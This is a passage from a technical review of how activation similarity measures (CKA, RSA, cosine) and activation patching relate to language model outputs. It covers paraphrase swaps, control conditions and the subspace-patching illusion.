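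To rule out effects of word order, they compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances in Llama were much smaller, at 0.11 to 0.22. But the reordered sentences share all their words, unlike the sentences with ambiguous words, which share few. A closer control would put "bank" in two differently worded sentences about money.

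The rise in KL divergence could also reflect the length of the activations. If one prediction gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another reverses them, the divergence is 0.08. Multiplying all the scores behind these probabilities by ten changes the probabilities to about 98% and 2% and raises the divergence to 3.9, but leaves the cosine between the scores unchanged. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each activation by the output matrix but don't mention the normalisation a model applies first. If they left it out, longer activations in late layers would have made the predictions look more different.

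This objection doesn't apply to a result from GPT-2. For words with related meanings, the cosine distance between activations fell from 0.19 in the middle layers to 0.15 in the late layers, while the cosine distance between the token scores computed from those activations rose from 0.29 to 0.41. Cosine ignores length in both cases, so the output matrix must give more weight to differences in direction than the cosine between activations does.

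### Models that agree internally but not in their answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families on the same 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday events. They computed linear CKA at the last token of each problem and averaged it over the 91 pairs among 14 of the models. They used the other two models, the largest, as a check on scale.

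CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easier ones, which at least ten solved. The share of common nearest neighbours was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 compared with 0.584). For 83 of the 91 model pairs, CKA was also higher on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951 on average) than on problems where they agreed (0.906).

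The pattern depended on the subject. Hard science problems scored 0.110 higher than easy ones, and hard problems about misconceptions scored 0.084 higher, but for everyday events the difference was only 0.007. In mathematics, easy problems scored higher than hard ones (0.89 against 0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas other subjects allow several methods. They call this a post-hoc explanation that needs independent testing.

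Another possible explanation is that standard CKA is higher for small sets of problems. With a participation ratio (effective number of directions) of 10, unrelated activations would score 0.53 on 20 problems and 0.13 on 80. If few science problems were hard and few mathematics problems were easy, this bias would produce both patterns. It doesn't easily explain the pooled result, where the two sets were of similar size. Nor does it explain the results for four models without instruction tuning, for which CKA was 0.962 on 173 hard problems and 0.827 on 100 easy ones. Computing debiased CKA within each benchmark would show whether the bias is responsible for the patterns.

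Usama and Chang also report that CKA falls from 0.875 before the "decision point" to 0.274 after it. They place this point at the first layer where a classifier predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The classifier may only be detecting how hard the problem is, so this layer may not be where the model's answer is determined. They also give an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The drop fits the idea that models can represent problems similarly but produce different answers, but the numbers are too inconsistent to be strong evidence for it.

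Their CKA of 0.000 for the token vectors that enter the first layer may be an artefact, though they attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. If every prompt in a set ends with the same token, that token's starting vector is the same in every row. Centring then turns the matrix into zeros, and CKA is undefined.

They also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. However, a direction that separates easy problems from hard ones doesn't encode whether the answer is A or B, so removing it would probably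 change few answers.

### A decodable count and a wrong answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, the counting study described earlier, found that activations and answers can diverge within a single model. When asked how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, while Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Yet at the layers where the wrong answers formed, a linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, explained at least 95% of the variation in the true count.

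The study traced the error to late feed-forward networks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the logit lens showed 10 as the leading number just before one of these networks and 14 just after it. Replacing this network's output with its average over lists of different words changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11 and gave correct answers for lists of nine and eleven apples. Separating the ten words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces gave the correct answer, 10. With these separators, the feed-forward network lowered the wrong answer's score relative to the correct answer's instead of raising it.

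The two wordings shared a decoded count of 10 but received different answers. This network pushed towards the wrong answer for both, by 1.75 for the wording that failed and 1.06 for the one that succeeded. The decoded count was evidently only part of what determined the answer, and the two activations could have differed in many other ways. The study found a mismatch between decoded content and output, but it computed no cosine or CKA between the activations, so it does not show that two activations with a high similarity score gave different answers.

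In lists of one repeated word, the count always rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe trained on 13 such lists could succeed by detecting prompt length, even if the model never counted the apples. Lists of constant length with varying numbers of apples would distinguish count from prompt length.

### The same function with different geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give exact results for the reverse case. They study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so that the output is

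y = W₂W₁x

and the activation in between is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes every activation from h to Qh but leaves every output the same. The second layer undoes whatever the first one adds. Steck and colleagues' rescaling of user and item embeddings is a special case.

Two networks can produce identical outputs even when their activations get very low similarity scores. Suppose four prompts cover every combination of two features, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1, and the correct output is (a, b). One network stores the features as (10a, b) and multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 at the end. Another stores them as (a, 10b) and multiplies the second by 0.1. Both give the correct output for every prompt. But the first network's activations vary mostly with a and the second's mostly with b, so linear CKA between them is only 0.02, and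 RSA with squared distances is −0.48.

Besides stretching or rotating its activations, a network can keep information that the task doesn't require, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its output on the training data.

Braun and colleagues then identify two kinds of solution in which the function determines the geometry, apart from rotations and reflections. The first kind minimises the combined squared size of the two weight matrices. The second minimises the combined squared size of the activations and the second layer's weights. RSA between two solutions of the same kind stayed constant as the researchers varied the weights without changing the function. RSA between solutions of different kinds was imperfect even when they computed the same function.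 When either network was an unconstrained solution, the score fluctuated unpredictably.

Training may favour the constrained solutions. Braun and colleagues prove that small random errors in the weights do the least damage when the activations and the second layer's weights are small. Training methods that keep weights small could therefore make similarity scores more informative than the elephant example suggests, though the proofs cover only linear networks. Requiring robustness to input errors or good performance on new data does not restrict the geometry in the same way.

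They also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. Adding neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero changes every similarity score but leaves the outputs exactly the same, whatever those neurons respond to.

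### Which coordinate changes a transformer allows

The geometry of activations is less arbitrary in language models such as Llama and Qwen than in linear networks, because each block first applies RMS normalisation, which in effect divides an activation by its length. This rules out most invertible changes to the residual stream, including Steck and colleagues' stretching of single coordinates.

Suppose we replace every activation x in the stream with Qx. We could multiply the components that write to the stream by Q and those that read from it by Q⁻¹, after merging the normalisation's own weights into the components that read. But the normalisation between them would now divide by the length of Qx instead of the length of x. The outputs stay the same for all possible activations only if Q changes every length by the same factor, so Q must be a rotation or reflection, perhaps combined with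 a uniform scaling. A model produces only some of the possible activations, and other transformations might in principle satisfy the condition for those.

Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling don't change cosine similarity, CKA or ordinary RSA. The simple argument from invertible matrices therefore fails for these residual streams.

GPT-2 and Pythia use a different normalisation, which first subtracts the average of an activation's entries. Adding the same number to every entry of every activation therefore doesn't change the output, but it can change the cosine greatly. For example, the activations (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding 10 to each entry gives (11, 9, 10) and (9, 11, 10), which have a cosine of 0.987. Pearson correlation removes such a constant, yet it ranked pairs almost exactly as cosine did in Parupudi's 19 models, which suggests that any such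 constant is small in trained models.

Some activations inside the blocks can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. In the feed-forward networks of Llama and Qwen, each neuron's value is a product of two terms, one of them linear in the input. Multiplying the linear term by ten and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by ten preserves the output but increases that neuron's influence on any cosine similarity. Similarity scores for neurons, like those for attention keys, therefore need more justification than scores for the residual stream.

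Even in fixed coordinates, two activations with a high cosine can lead to different outputs. The vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a readout of the second coordinate gives them opposite signs. Rotating the vectors and the readout together changes neither the cosine nor the outputs. Fixing the coordinates answers only the objection that one could change the cosine at will without changing the model's behaviour.

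### When similarity guarantees the same function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. Their definition of "similar" is much stricter than a high score. Let X be the input and Z₁ and Z₂ two representations of it. They count as representationally similar if

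I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the conditional mutual information, the information about the input X that Z₂ contains and Z₁ does not. If both this and I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) are zero, the two representations contain the same information about the input. Functional similarity is defined the same way, with the correct output Y in place of X. When Y depends only on X, equal information about X implies equal information about Y, so the first kind of similarity guarantees functional similarity.

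Different activations can lead to the same output, because two representations can contain the same information about the output but keep different irrelevant details. Whether two representations are equivalent also depends on the task. Two that are equivalent for predicting the exact boiling point of water are also equivalent for predicting whether it is above 50°C, but two that are equivalent for the second task may not be equivalent for the first.

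For language models, the unrestricted definition is too easy to satisfy. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations. Each activation therefore determines its prompt, and no other activation can add information about that prompt. By this definition, any two layers of any two such models would be functionally similar. The term also means only that an ideal readout could obtain the same predictions from both layers, so the models' own later layers may still give different answers.

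Almudévar and Ortega tighten the definition by limiting which maps can connect the two representations, for example to rotations or to linear maps with an offset. In practice, they measure the share of the variance in one representation that such a map can predict from the other, in both directions, and use the lower value as the score. A score of 1 means that each representation can be reconstructed exactly from the other, and the guarantee then still holds if the permitted maps meet certain conditions.

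The proof does not extend to scores below 1. Suppose two representations each have a first coordinate with a variance of 100 and a second with a variance of 0.01. If the first coordinates match exactly and the second coordinates are independent, the score is 0.9999. But if the answer depends only on the sign of the second coordinate, a readout could be perfect with one representation and no better than chance with the other. Only a limit on how strongly the readout amplifies small differences could rule this out. The gradient serves this purpose in Liu and Chu's bound.

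For similarity scores below 1, Almudévar and Ortega's evidence is experimental and comes from 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which passes one network's activations through a trained map into the rest of another network. They counted a pair of layers as functionally similar if stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. The share of pairs that passed approached 100% as representational similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low representational similarity also passed.

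In the fully connected networks tested, with maps restricted to rotation and scaling, the reconstruction score explained 93.7% of the variation in CKA and 91.2% in RSA. This supports using the two measures as approximate guides to how well one set of activations can be reconstructed from another. But the experiments included no transformers, so they don't establish a safe threshold for language models.

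The guarantee also allows one set of activations to be mapped onto the other, a step the model doesn't perform when it answers two paraphrases. If each paraphrase's activation is its original's rotated by 180 degrees, a rotation reconstructs one set perfectly from the other and the score is 1. The model's later layers process both sets without applying that rotation, so they may respond to them quite differently. For paraphrases in one model at the same layer and token, the relevant comparison is therefore between the activations as they are, with no mapping applied.

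### Where similarity does predict behaviour

Liu and Chu found that models with a higher average bound tended to be more sensitive to the choice of template. They measured sensitivity as the share of template pairs in which only one template led to a correct answer, averaged over questions. The relation held within each model family, though each family had only two or three members. The bound includes the gradient as well as the distance, so the result is not evidence that distance alone predicts sensitivity.

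They also tested the relation by replacing the activation for one template with the activation for another, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a model, and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66, 1.06 or 0.73, depending on the depth. The difference shrank in all 11 models and on all four sets of multiple-choice questions.

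The remaining difference presumably came from other tokens. Replacing every token's activations at a layer would have made the outputs identical, because the later layers would have had the same input. Still, the experiment shows that differences in the replaced activations affect the output. It doesn't show that a partial increase in similarity would bring the outputs proportionally closer, because the replacement removed differences in every direction at once. In the yes/no model, moving from (−10, 0.1) to (10, 0.1) closes a distance of 20 without changing the answer, while moving from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1) covers a distance of 0.2 and reverses it.

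Among different models, the link between similar activations and similar outputs appears under narrower conditions. Ciernik and colleagues found that vision models with similar activations had similar accuracy mainly on images from a single domain. The mathematics problems in Usama and Chang may be a comparable case, unless the higher CKA on easy problems is due to the size of the sets. A narrow task leaves fewer features that could dominate the similarity score without affecting the answer.

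The successful and unsuccessful predictions differ mainly in whether the comparison accounts for how the rest of the model processes the activation. Liu and Chu's bound includes the gradient, and their replacements pass through the model's later layers. Almudévar and Ortega trained maps into the rest of a network and measured the resulting accuracy. By contrast, CKA between two language models doesn't involve either model's later layers, and the late-layer cosine between ambiguous words doesn't account for how the output matrix weights each direction.

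A near-perfect similarity score leaves little room for differences that could change the output, unless later layers amplify them strongly. A CKA of 0.83 or 0.90 leaves plenty of room, so even a reliable gap between those two values is weak evidence of which models will give the same answer.

For two paraphrases in one model, the dot product g · (h₁ − h₀) is more informative than the distance between the activations because it keeps only the part of the difference that affects the output. It is still an approximation. For an early layer, it would also have to include the activations of every token that can influence the answer.

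## Swapping activations between paraphrases as a causal test

Activation patching puts an activation from one run of a model into another, so the model's later layers determine which differences matter. The result can still mislead, because a swap may change the output, or leave it unchanged, for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts. The donor is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The recipient is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". The test takes three runs:

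1. Run the model on the donor and store its activation at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on the recipient and record the output.
3. Run the model on the recipient again, replace its activation at the chosen layer and token with the stored one, and let the later layers continue as usual.

The usual measure of the effect compares two logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Then

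recovery = (LD in the patched run − LD for the recipient) / (LD for the donor − LD for the recipient)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on this difference, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's. If LD is 4 for the donor, −6 for the recipient and 1.5 after patching, the score is 7.5/10, or 0.75. In this example, the model ranks Paris above Rome once the score passes 0.6. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

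### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose a researcher swaps activations between "What is the capital of France?" and "In which city does the French government sit?", and the model still answers Paris. The two activations may be interchangeable, or the later layers might not use the swapped activation, or they might recover the country from its own token. In the last two cases, the model would still answer Paris if the activation came from an unrelated question, such as one about the Sistine Chapel.

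The recovery score isn't useful here, because the model favours Paris by similar margins on both prompts and the denominator is therefore close to zero. If the logit difference is 6.0 for the donor, 5.8 for the recipient and 5.5 after patching, recovery is −1.5, although the model's preference barely changed.

A swap between prompts with the same answer is therefore most informative when it changes the model's answer. If the model no longer answers "Paris", the two activations were not interchangeable at that site.

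### Moving the answer from Rome to Paris

A better test puts each activation into a prompt that has a different answer. The two questions about France are the donors, and "What is the capital of Italy?" is the recipient. The researcher patches each donor's activation into the recipient at the same layer and checks whether both shift the answer toward Paris by the same amount.

The final token is a sensible place to start. It is a question mark in all three prompts, so a swap there can make the model answer "Paris" only if the model has already moved information about France to that position. A swap in an early layer at the country's own token would do little more than replace one word with another.

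The recipient's wording favours the first donor, which differs from it by a single word. Adding a second recipient, "In which city does the Italian government sit?", balances the design. The recovery scores might then look like this:

| Donor | Into "What is the capital of Italy?" | Into "In which city does the Italian government sit?" |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | 0.90 | 0.70 |
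| "In which city does the French government sit?" | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the full table, each donor works best in a recipient worded like itself, so the activations contain something tied to the wording as well as the meaning. A researcher who tested only the first recipient would instead conclude that the first wording carries more of the meaning.

Donors with different effects can have the same score, because the shift is divided by a different number for each donor. A shift of 7 out of a possible 14 and a shift of 5 out of a possible 10 both score 0.5, so researchers should report the shifts as well.

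One pair of countries is not enough to show that two wordings have equal effects. The researcher needs many countries and should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, since a small, noisy sample could easily show no significant difference even if the effects differ. The set should exclude countries like the Netherlands, where the government sits in The Hague but the capital is Amsterdam.

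Even if both donors move the answer to Paris equally, they might contain only the finished answer. A recipient with a different question about Italy, such as "What language do most Italians speak?", can help check this. If both donors change the answer to French, they pass on the country. If they change it to Paris, they also pass on the request for a capital, or the answer itself.

### Controls for the test

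The recovery score can be high even when the patch adds no information from the donor. In the Eiffel Tower example, a patch that only erased the Colosseum and left Paris and Rome equally likely would raise LD from −6 to 0, which gives a score of 0.6. The Italy test needs controls that measure this effect and others like it.

| Control | Example | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated donor | "Who painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel?" | Recovery that comes from erasing Italy |
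| Donor with similar wording but a different meaning | "What is the capital of Spain?" | Recovery that comes from the wording |
| Random vector of equal norm | A random direction, scaled to the length of the donor's activation | Recovery that comes from any disturbance of that size |
| Site expected to have no effect | An earlier token, after the last layer | Errors in the code |

If unrelated donors scored 0.6, the 0.70 for a donor with different wording would be only slightly better than the score from erasing Italy. The question about Spain should change the answer to Madrid, so the researcher needs to record the model's top answer as well as LD. The random vector is the easiest control to beat, because later layers may respond to it in ways that no real activation would cause. Patching an earlier token after the last layer should score exactly 0, because there are no more attention layers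 to move its information to the final token.

Patching the final token after the last layer succeeds trivially because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that vector alone, so every donor reproduces its own output. Two questions about France would both give Paris, which shows only that the model answered both correctly. Scott and colleagues' late swaps succeeded for largely the same reason. The useful evidence comes from earlier layers, where paraphrase donors can succeed while controls fail.

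### How the metric and the corruption change the result

The recipient is often an altered, or "corrupted", version of the donor. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting it. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and the other adds large random noise to the key words' starting vectors. When they patched groups of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced words.

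They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Several of its attention heads (separate units within an attention block) copy the right name to the output. In ordinary prompts, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that guide these copying heads brought the recovery score to 1.04 when the recipient had replaced names, but only 0.49 when it had noise. The researchers therefore recommend replacing words where possible, as in the question about Italy.

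Zhang and Nanda also recommend logit difference over probability. One head in GPT-2 Small pushes the model away from the right name, but probability failed to detect it. The right name already had an average probability of only 0.03 in the recipient run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The probability of Paris likewise starts near zero in a question about Italy, so it would barely change even if a donor's activations pushed the model away from Paris. Logit difference avoids this problem and cancels any effect that raises both cities' logits equally. However, it leaves out every other answer, so the KL divergence between the full probability distributions is worth reporting too.

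When Zhang and Nanda patched three, five and ten neighbouring feed-forward layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, respectively. An effect from patching a group of layers therefore does not show that any single layer in it holds the relevant content.

### Wordings of different length and unnatural states

The two questions about France have seven and nine tokens if each word and question mark counts as one, so a researcher cannot copy every activation to the same position. Patching only the final token avoids this problem, but the other tokens still describe Italy. Later layers can use information from those tokens to restore the answer "Rome", so a low recovery score may understate what the donor's activation contains.

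Another option is to match tokens by role, such as the tokens that refer to the country. But the model has processed different text before each one, "What is the capital of" before "France" and "In which city does the" before "French". Padding the shorter prompt puts the final tokens in the same position but adds tokens that ordinary prompts don't contain.

Even a correctly aligned patch combines natural activations into a state that no prompt would normally produce. The final token's activation comes from a question about France, while every other activation comes from one about Italy, and the model may respond to the conflict itself. A same-answer swap gives a rough measure of how much damage the mixture causes. It patches a France activation from one wording into a France question in the other wording and checks whether the answer stays at Paris.

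### Backup pathways and dormant routes

A patch can also fail because the model compensates for it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over when the researchers disabled another component. A single patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the site. Patching several suspected routes together can reveal a backup, but the result then applies only to the group as a whole.

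The main concern of Makelov and colleagues is the opposite error, in which a patch succeeds at a site the model was not using. It can happen when a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the patched activation is

recipient + (donor · v − recipient · v) v

They demonstrate the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

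Suppose the donor's input is 5 and the recipient's is 1, so their hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching only the second changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. But patching along the direction halfway between these two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output. The difference between the inputs in the first unit has raised the second unit from 0 to 2.

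Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The names could come in either order, and the researchers wanted to find where the model stores that order. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to have the largest possible effect when patched. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value of 100% means no preference remains, and a negative value means the preference grew.

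| What they replaced | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The layer's whole hidden activation | −8% |
| The part along the trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only the component of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% |
| Only the component that cannot reach the output | 0% |

The trained direction appeared to encode the order of the names, but replacing the whole activation did not weaken the model's preference. Removing the component of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output eliminated most of the effect. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 hidden dimensions cannot influence its output, because the layer compresses its hidden activation into 768 dimensions before adding it to the residual stream.

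Makelov and colleagues accept subspace patching in some cases. In the residual stream, patching along a trained direction reduced the preference by 140.7% and replacing the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%, so the two results agreed. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they support the direction they found there with further tests of how the model uses it. They acknowledge that in the three-unit network, the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on the choice of coordinates.

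The risk is high when researchers look for a "meaning direction" by choosing the direction that best moves answers between paraphrases. They should at least patch the whole activation as well, and repeat the test after removing any component that cannot affect the output.

### Task-describing heads that different prompts share

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published equivalent of the France and Italy test, but it concerns tasks. It compares prompts that specify a task with an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that specify it with examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The study covers 17 simple tasks in 13 models and reports its main results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

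Researchers found attention heads whose outputs, when converted into words, describe the task. For capital cities, the words included "cities" and "towns", and for antonyms they included "opposite" and "reverse". A head qualified if, in at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, at least one of its top ten words matched a prepared list. Among prompts the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads.

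To test what the heads do, Yang and colleagues averaged their activations over many prompts for one task, scaled the averages and patched them into prompts that gave only the query, such as "Japan:". Averaging removed the answer to any particular question. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from examples or from any of five instruction templates. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

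How strongly these heads activated also helped explain why one wording worked and another failed. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly on average. As the researchers added examples to a prompt, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. Patching amplified activations from successful prompts into failed ones corrected some of the failures.

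This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but not of a shared state. The same heads pass on a similar task signal for both styles, but its strength differs, and the rest of the activation may differ too. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it would not detect a difference in strength even if the weaker signal were too small to produce the right answer.

The amplified patches may have gone beyond the model's normal range. In a test on computer code, moderately boosting the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python, but a larger boost made it repeat the word "Python". Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as partial because earlier work found other task signals that differ between instructions and examples.

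### Swapping only the components that paraphrases share

Dasgupta and colleagues intervened on the directions described earlier, along which activations change with meaning but barely change under paraphrase. They replaced the part of the final token's activation along these directions with the same part from a donor. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and patched next-token probabilities.

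| Donor | KL divergence in Llama 3 8B | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.034–0.052 |
| Prompt with a changed meaning, from the same group | 0.360 | 0.337–0.427 |
| Prompt from another group | 0.986 | 0.974–0.986 |

The low values for paraphrases are weaker evidence than they appear. The method was designed to find directions along which paraphrases differ little, so the swap barely changed the input to the later layers, even for paraphrases not used to find the directions. A fairer comparison would use changes of equal size in other directions.

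The larger KL divergences for donors with other meanings show that the model is sensitive to these directions. But KL divergence measures only how much the output changed, so it doesn't show that the recipient adopted the donor's answer. To show that in the France and Italy test, the swap would have to produce Paris.

Dasgupta and colleagues also swapped the rest of the activation, and this noticeably changed the output even when the donor was a paraphrase. The results therefore suggest that paraphrases share a component of their activations, but that their whole activations are not interchangeable.

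Similarity scores poorly predict whether such components are interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) found this for translations in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that each model had solved correctly in six languages. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features. They then swapped the values of features active in both languages and measured the change in output per feature.

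They then trained a second type of autoencoder to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. This raised CKA between the languages' features at nearly every layer, but the effect on swapping depended on the model.

| Model | Change in CKA | Layers where swaps became less disruptive per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | +0.04 to +0.32 | 25 of 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to +0.67 | 7 of 17 |
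| Gemma 3 4B | +0.25 to +0.41 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in CKA, but its features became more interchangeable at fewer than half of its layers, and Gemma's became less interchangeable at every layer.

Bogdanov and Huang compared swaps between translations of the same problem with two controls that a paraphrase study could also use. The translation swaps disrupted the output less than swaps between different problems in 86% of comparisons, and less than random values in 93%. The first control is more informative because it usually rules out the possibility that translation swaps had little effect because later layers didn't use the features. The results suggest that translations of a problem produce a partly shared state, and that the amount of sharing varies between models.

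### Where changes in wording alter a political stance

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* applies patching to prompts whose wording changes the answer. The researchers asked four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rewrote the statements, either reversing the meaning or keeping it, for instance by using the passive or moving one phrase to the front ("It is the vaccination certificate that..."). Even the rewrites that kept the meaning typically shifted the ratings by about half a point to one point in some models.

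To find where the shift occurs, the researchers patched activations from the original statement into the run for the rewritten one. They patched only the final token because the prompts differed in length. They scored each patch by how much of the gap between the two runs' rating probabilities it removed. The score accounted for the order of the ratings, so moving probability from 2 to 6 counted more than moving it from 2 to 3.

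Replacing a layer's full output restored the original ratings best, especially in the middle and late layers. Replacing only the output of an attention block or a feed-forward network was less effective. The pattern was similar whether the rewrite kept the meaning or reversed it, so the researchers conclude that largely the same mechanism carries the shift to the final rating in both cases.

Much of this pattern would arise for any pair of prompts with different ratings, because patching the final token at later layers increasingly reproduces the donor's output. A more informative control would take the donor activation from a statement about another policy that received the same rating as the original. If that donor restored the rating equally well, the activation would contain the rating rather than the policy statement's meaning.

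The study therefore supports a shared mechanism for delivering the answer, but not a shared state for different wordings. The researchers similarly describe the patched sites as sufficient to restore the rating, but not as the origin of the shift.

### States that depend on the wording

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared asking a model which option in a multiple-choice question is correct (the support framing) with asking which options are incorrect (the elimination framing). They added an untrained token to the end of each prompt and padded the instructions so that this token had the same position in both. They then swapped the token's activations between the framings, across layers 11 to 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and 21 to 40 in GLM-4 9B.

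The activations for the two framings were mixed together in Qwen's early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate in the late layers. The table shows the effect of swapping the activations on a subset of MMLU and on MedQA-CH, a Chinese medical test. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both framings, divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

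| Model and questions | Support accuracy | Elimination accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

The swaps changed some answers, and accuracy rose under both framings in every test. A complete exchange of the two framings' answers would instead have exchanged their accuracies and left the overlap the same. The recipient's other tokens still contained its own instruction, so each patched run may have combined information from both framings, which could explain the rise.

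Replacing the activation with zeros or random values changed the model's responses far more than the swap did. This shows that the donor's activation was a more natural input than noise, but not that it carried a decision about the particular question. A donor with the opposite framing but a different question would test that.

Gao and colleagues found evidence that some internal states are specific to a question's wording and affect the output. However, the two framings are not ordinary paraphrases, because one asks for the correct option and the other asks for the incorrect ones. Even a perfectly consistent model would need different activations near the output to give different answers.

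A medical example is closer to an ordinary paraphrase. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked MedGemma-4B two questions about the same X-ray. For "Is there pleural effusion?", the logit for "yes" was 8.75 higher than the logit for "no". For "Is pleural fluid present?", it was 0.625 lower.

One sparse autoencoder feature in layer 17 was 0 for the first wording and 268 for the second. Removing this difference from the second run changed the margin to 2.0 in favour of "yes". The recovery was 2.625/9.375, or 28%. Patching ten other features recovered 8% on average, but those features had barely changed between the wordings, so they were a weak control.

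The result suggests a wording-specific mechanism, though it comes from a single pair of questions. It is also unclear what the feature represents. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. In a small test with another condition, its average value was 344.5 for presence questions and 0 for ruling-out questions. But the feature was also 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?", which asks whether a finding is present.
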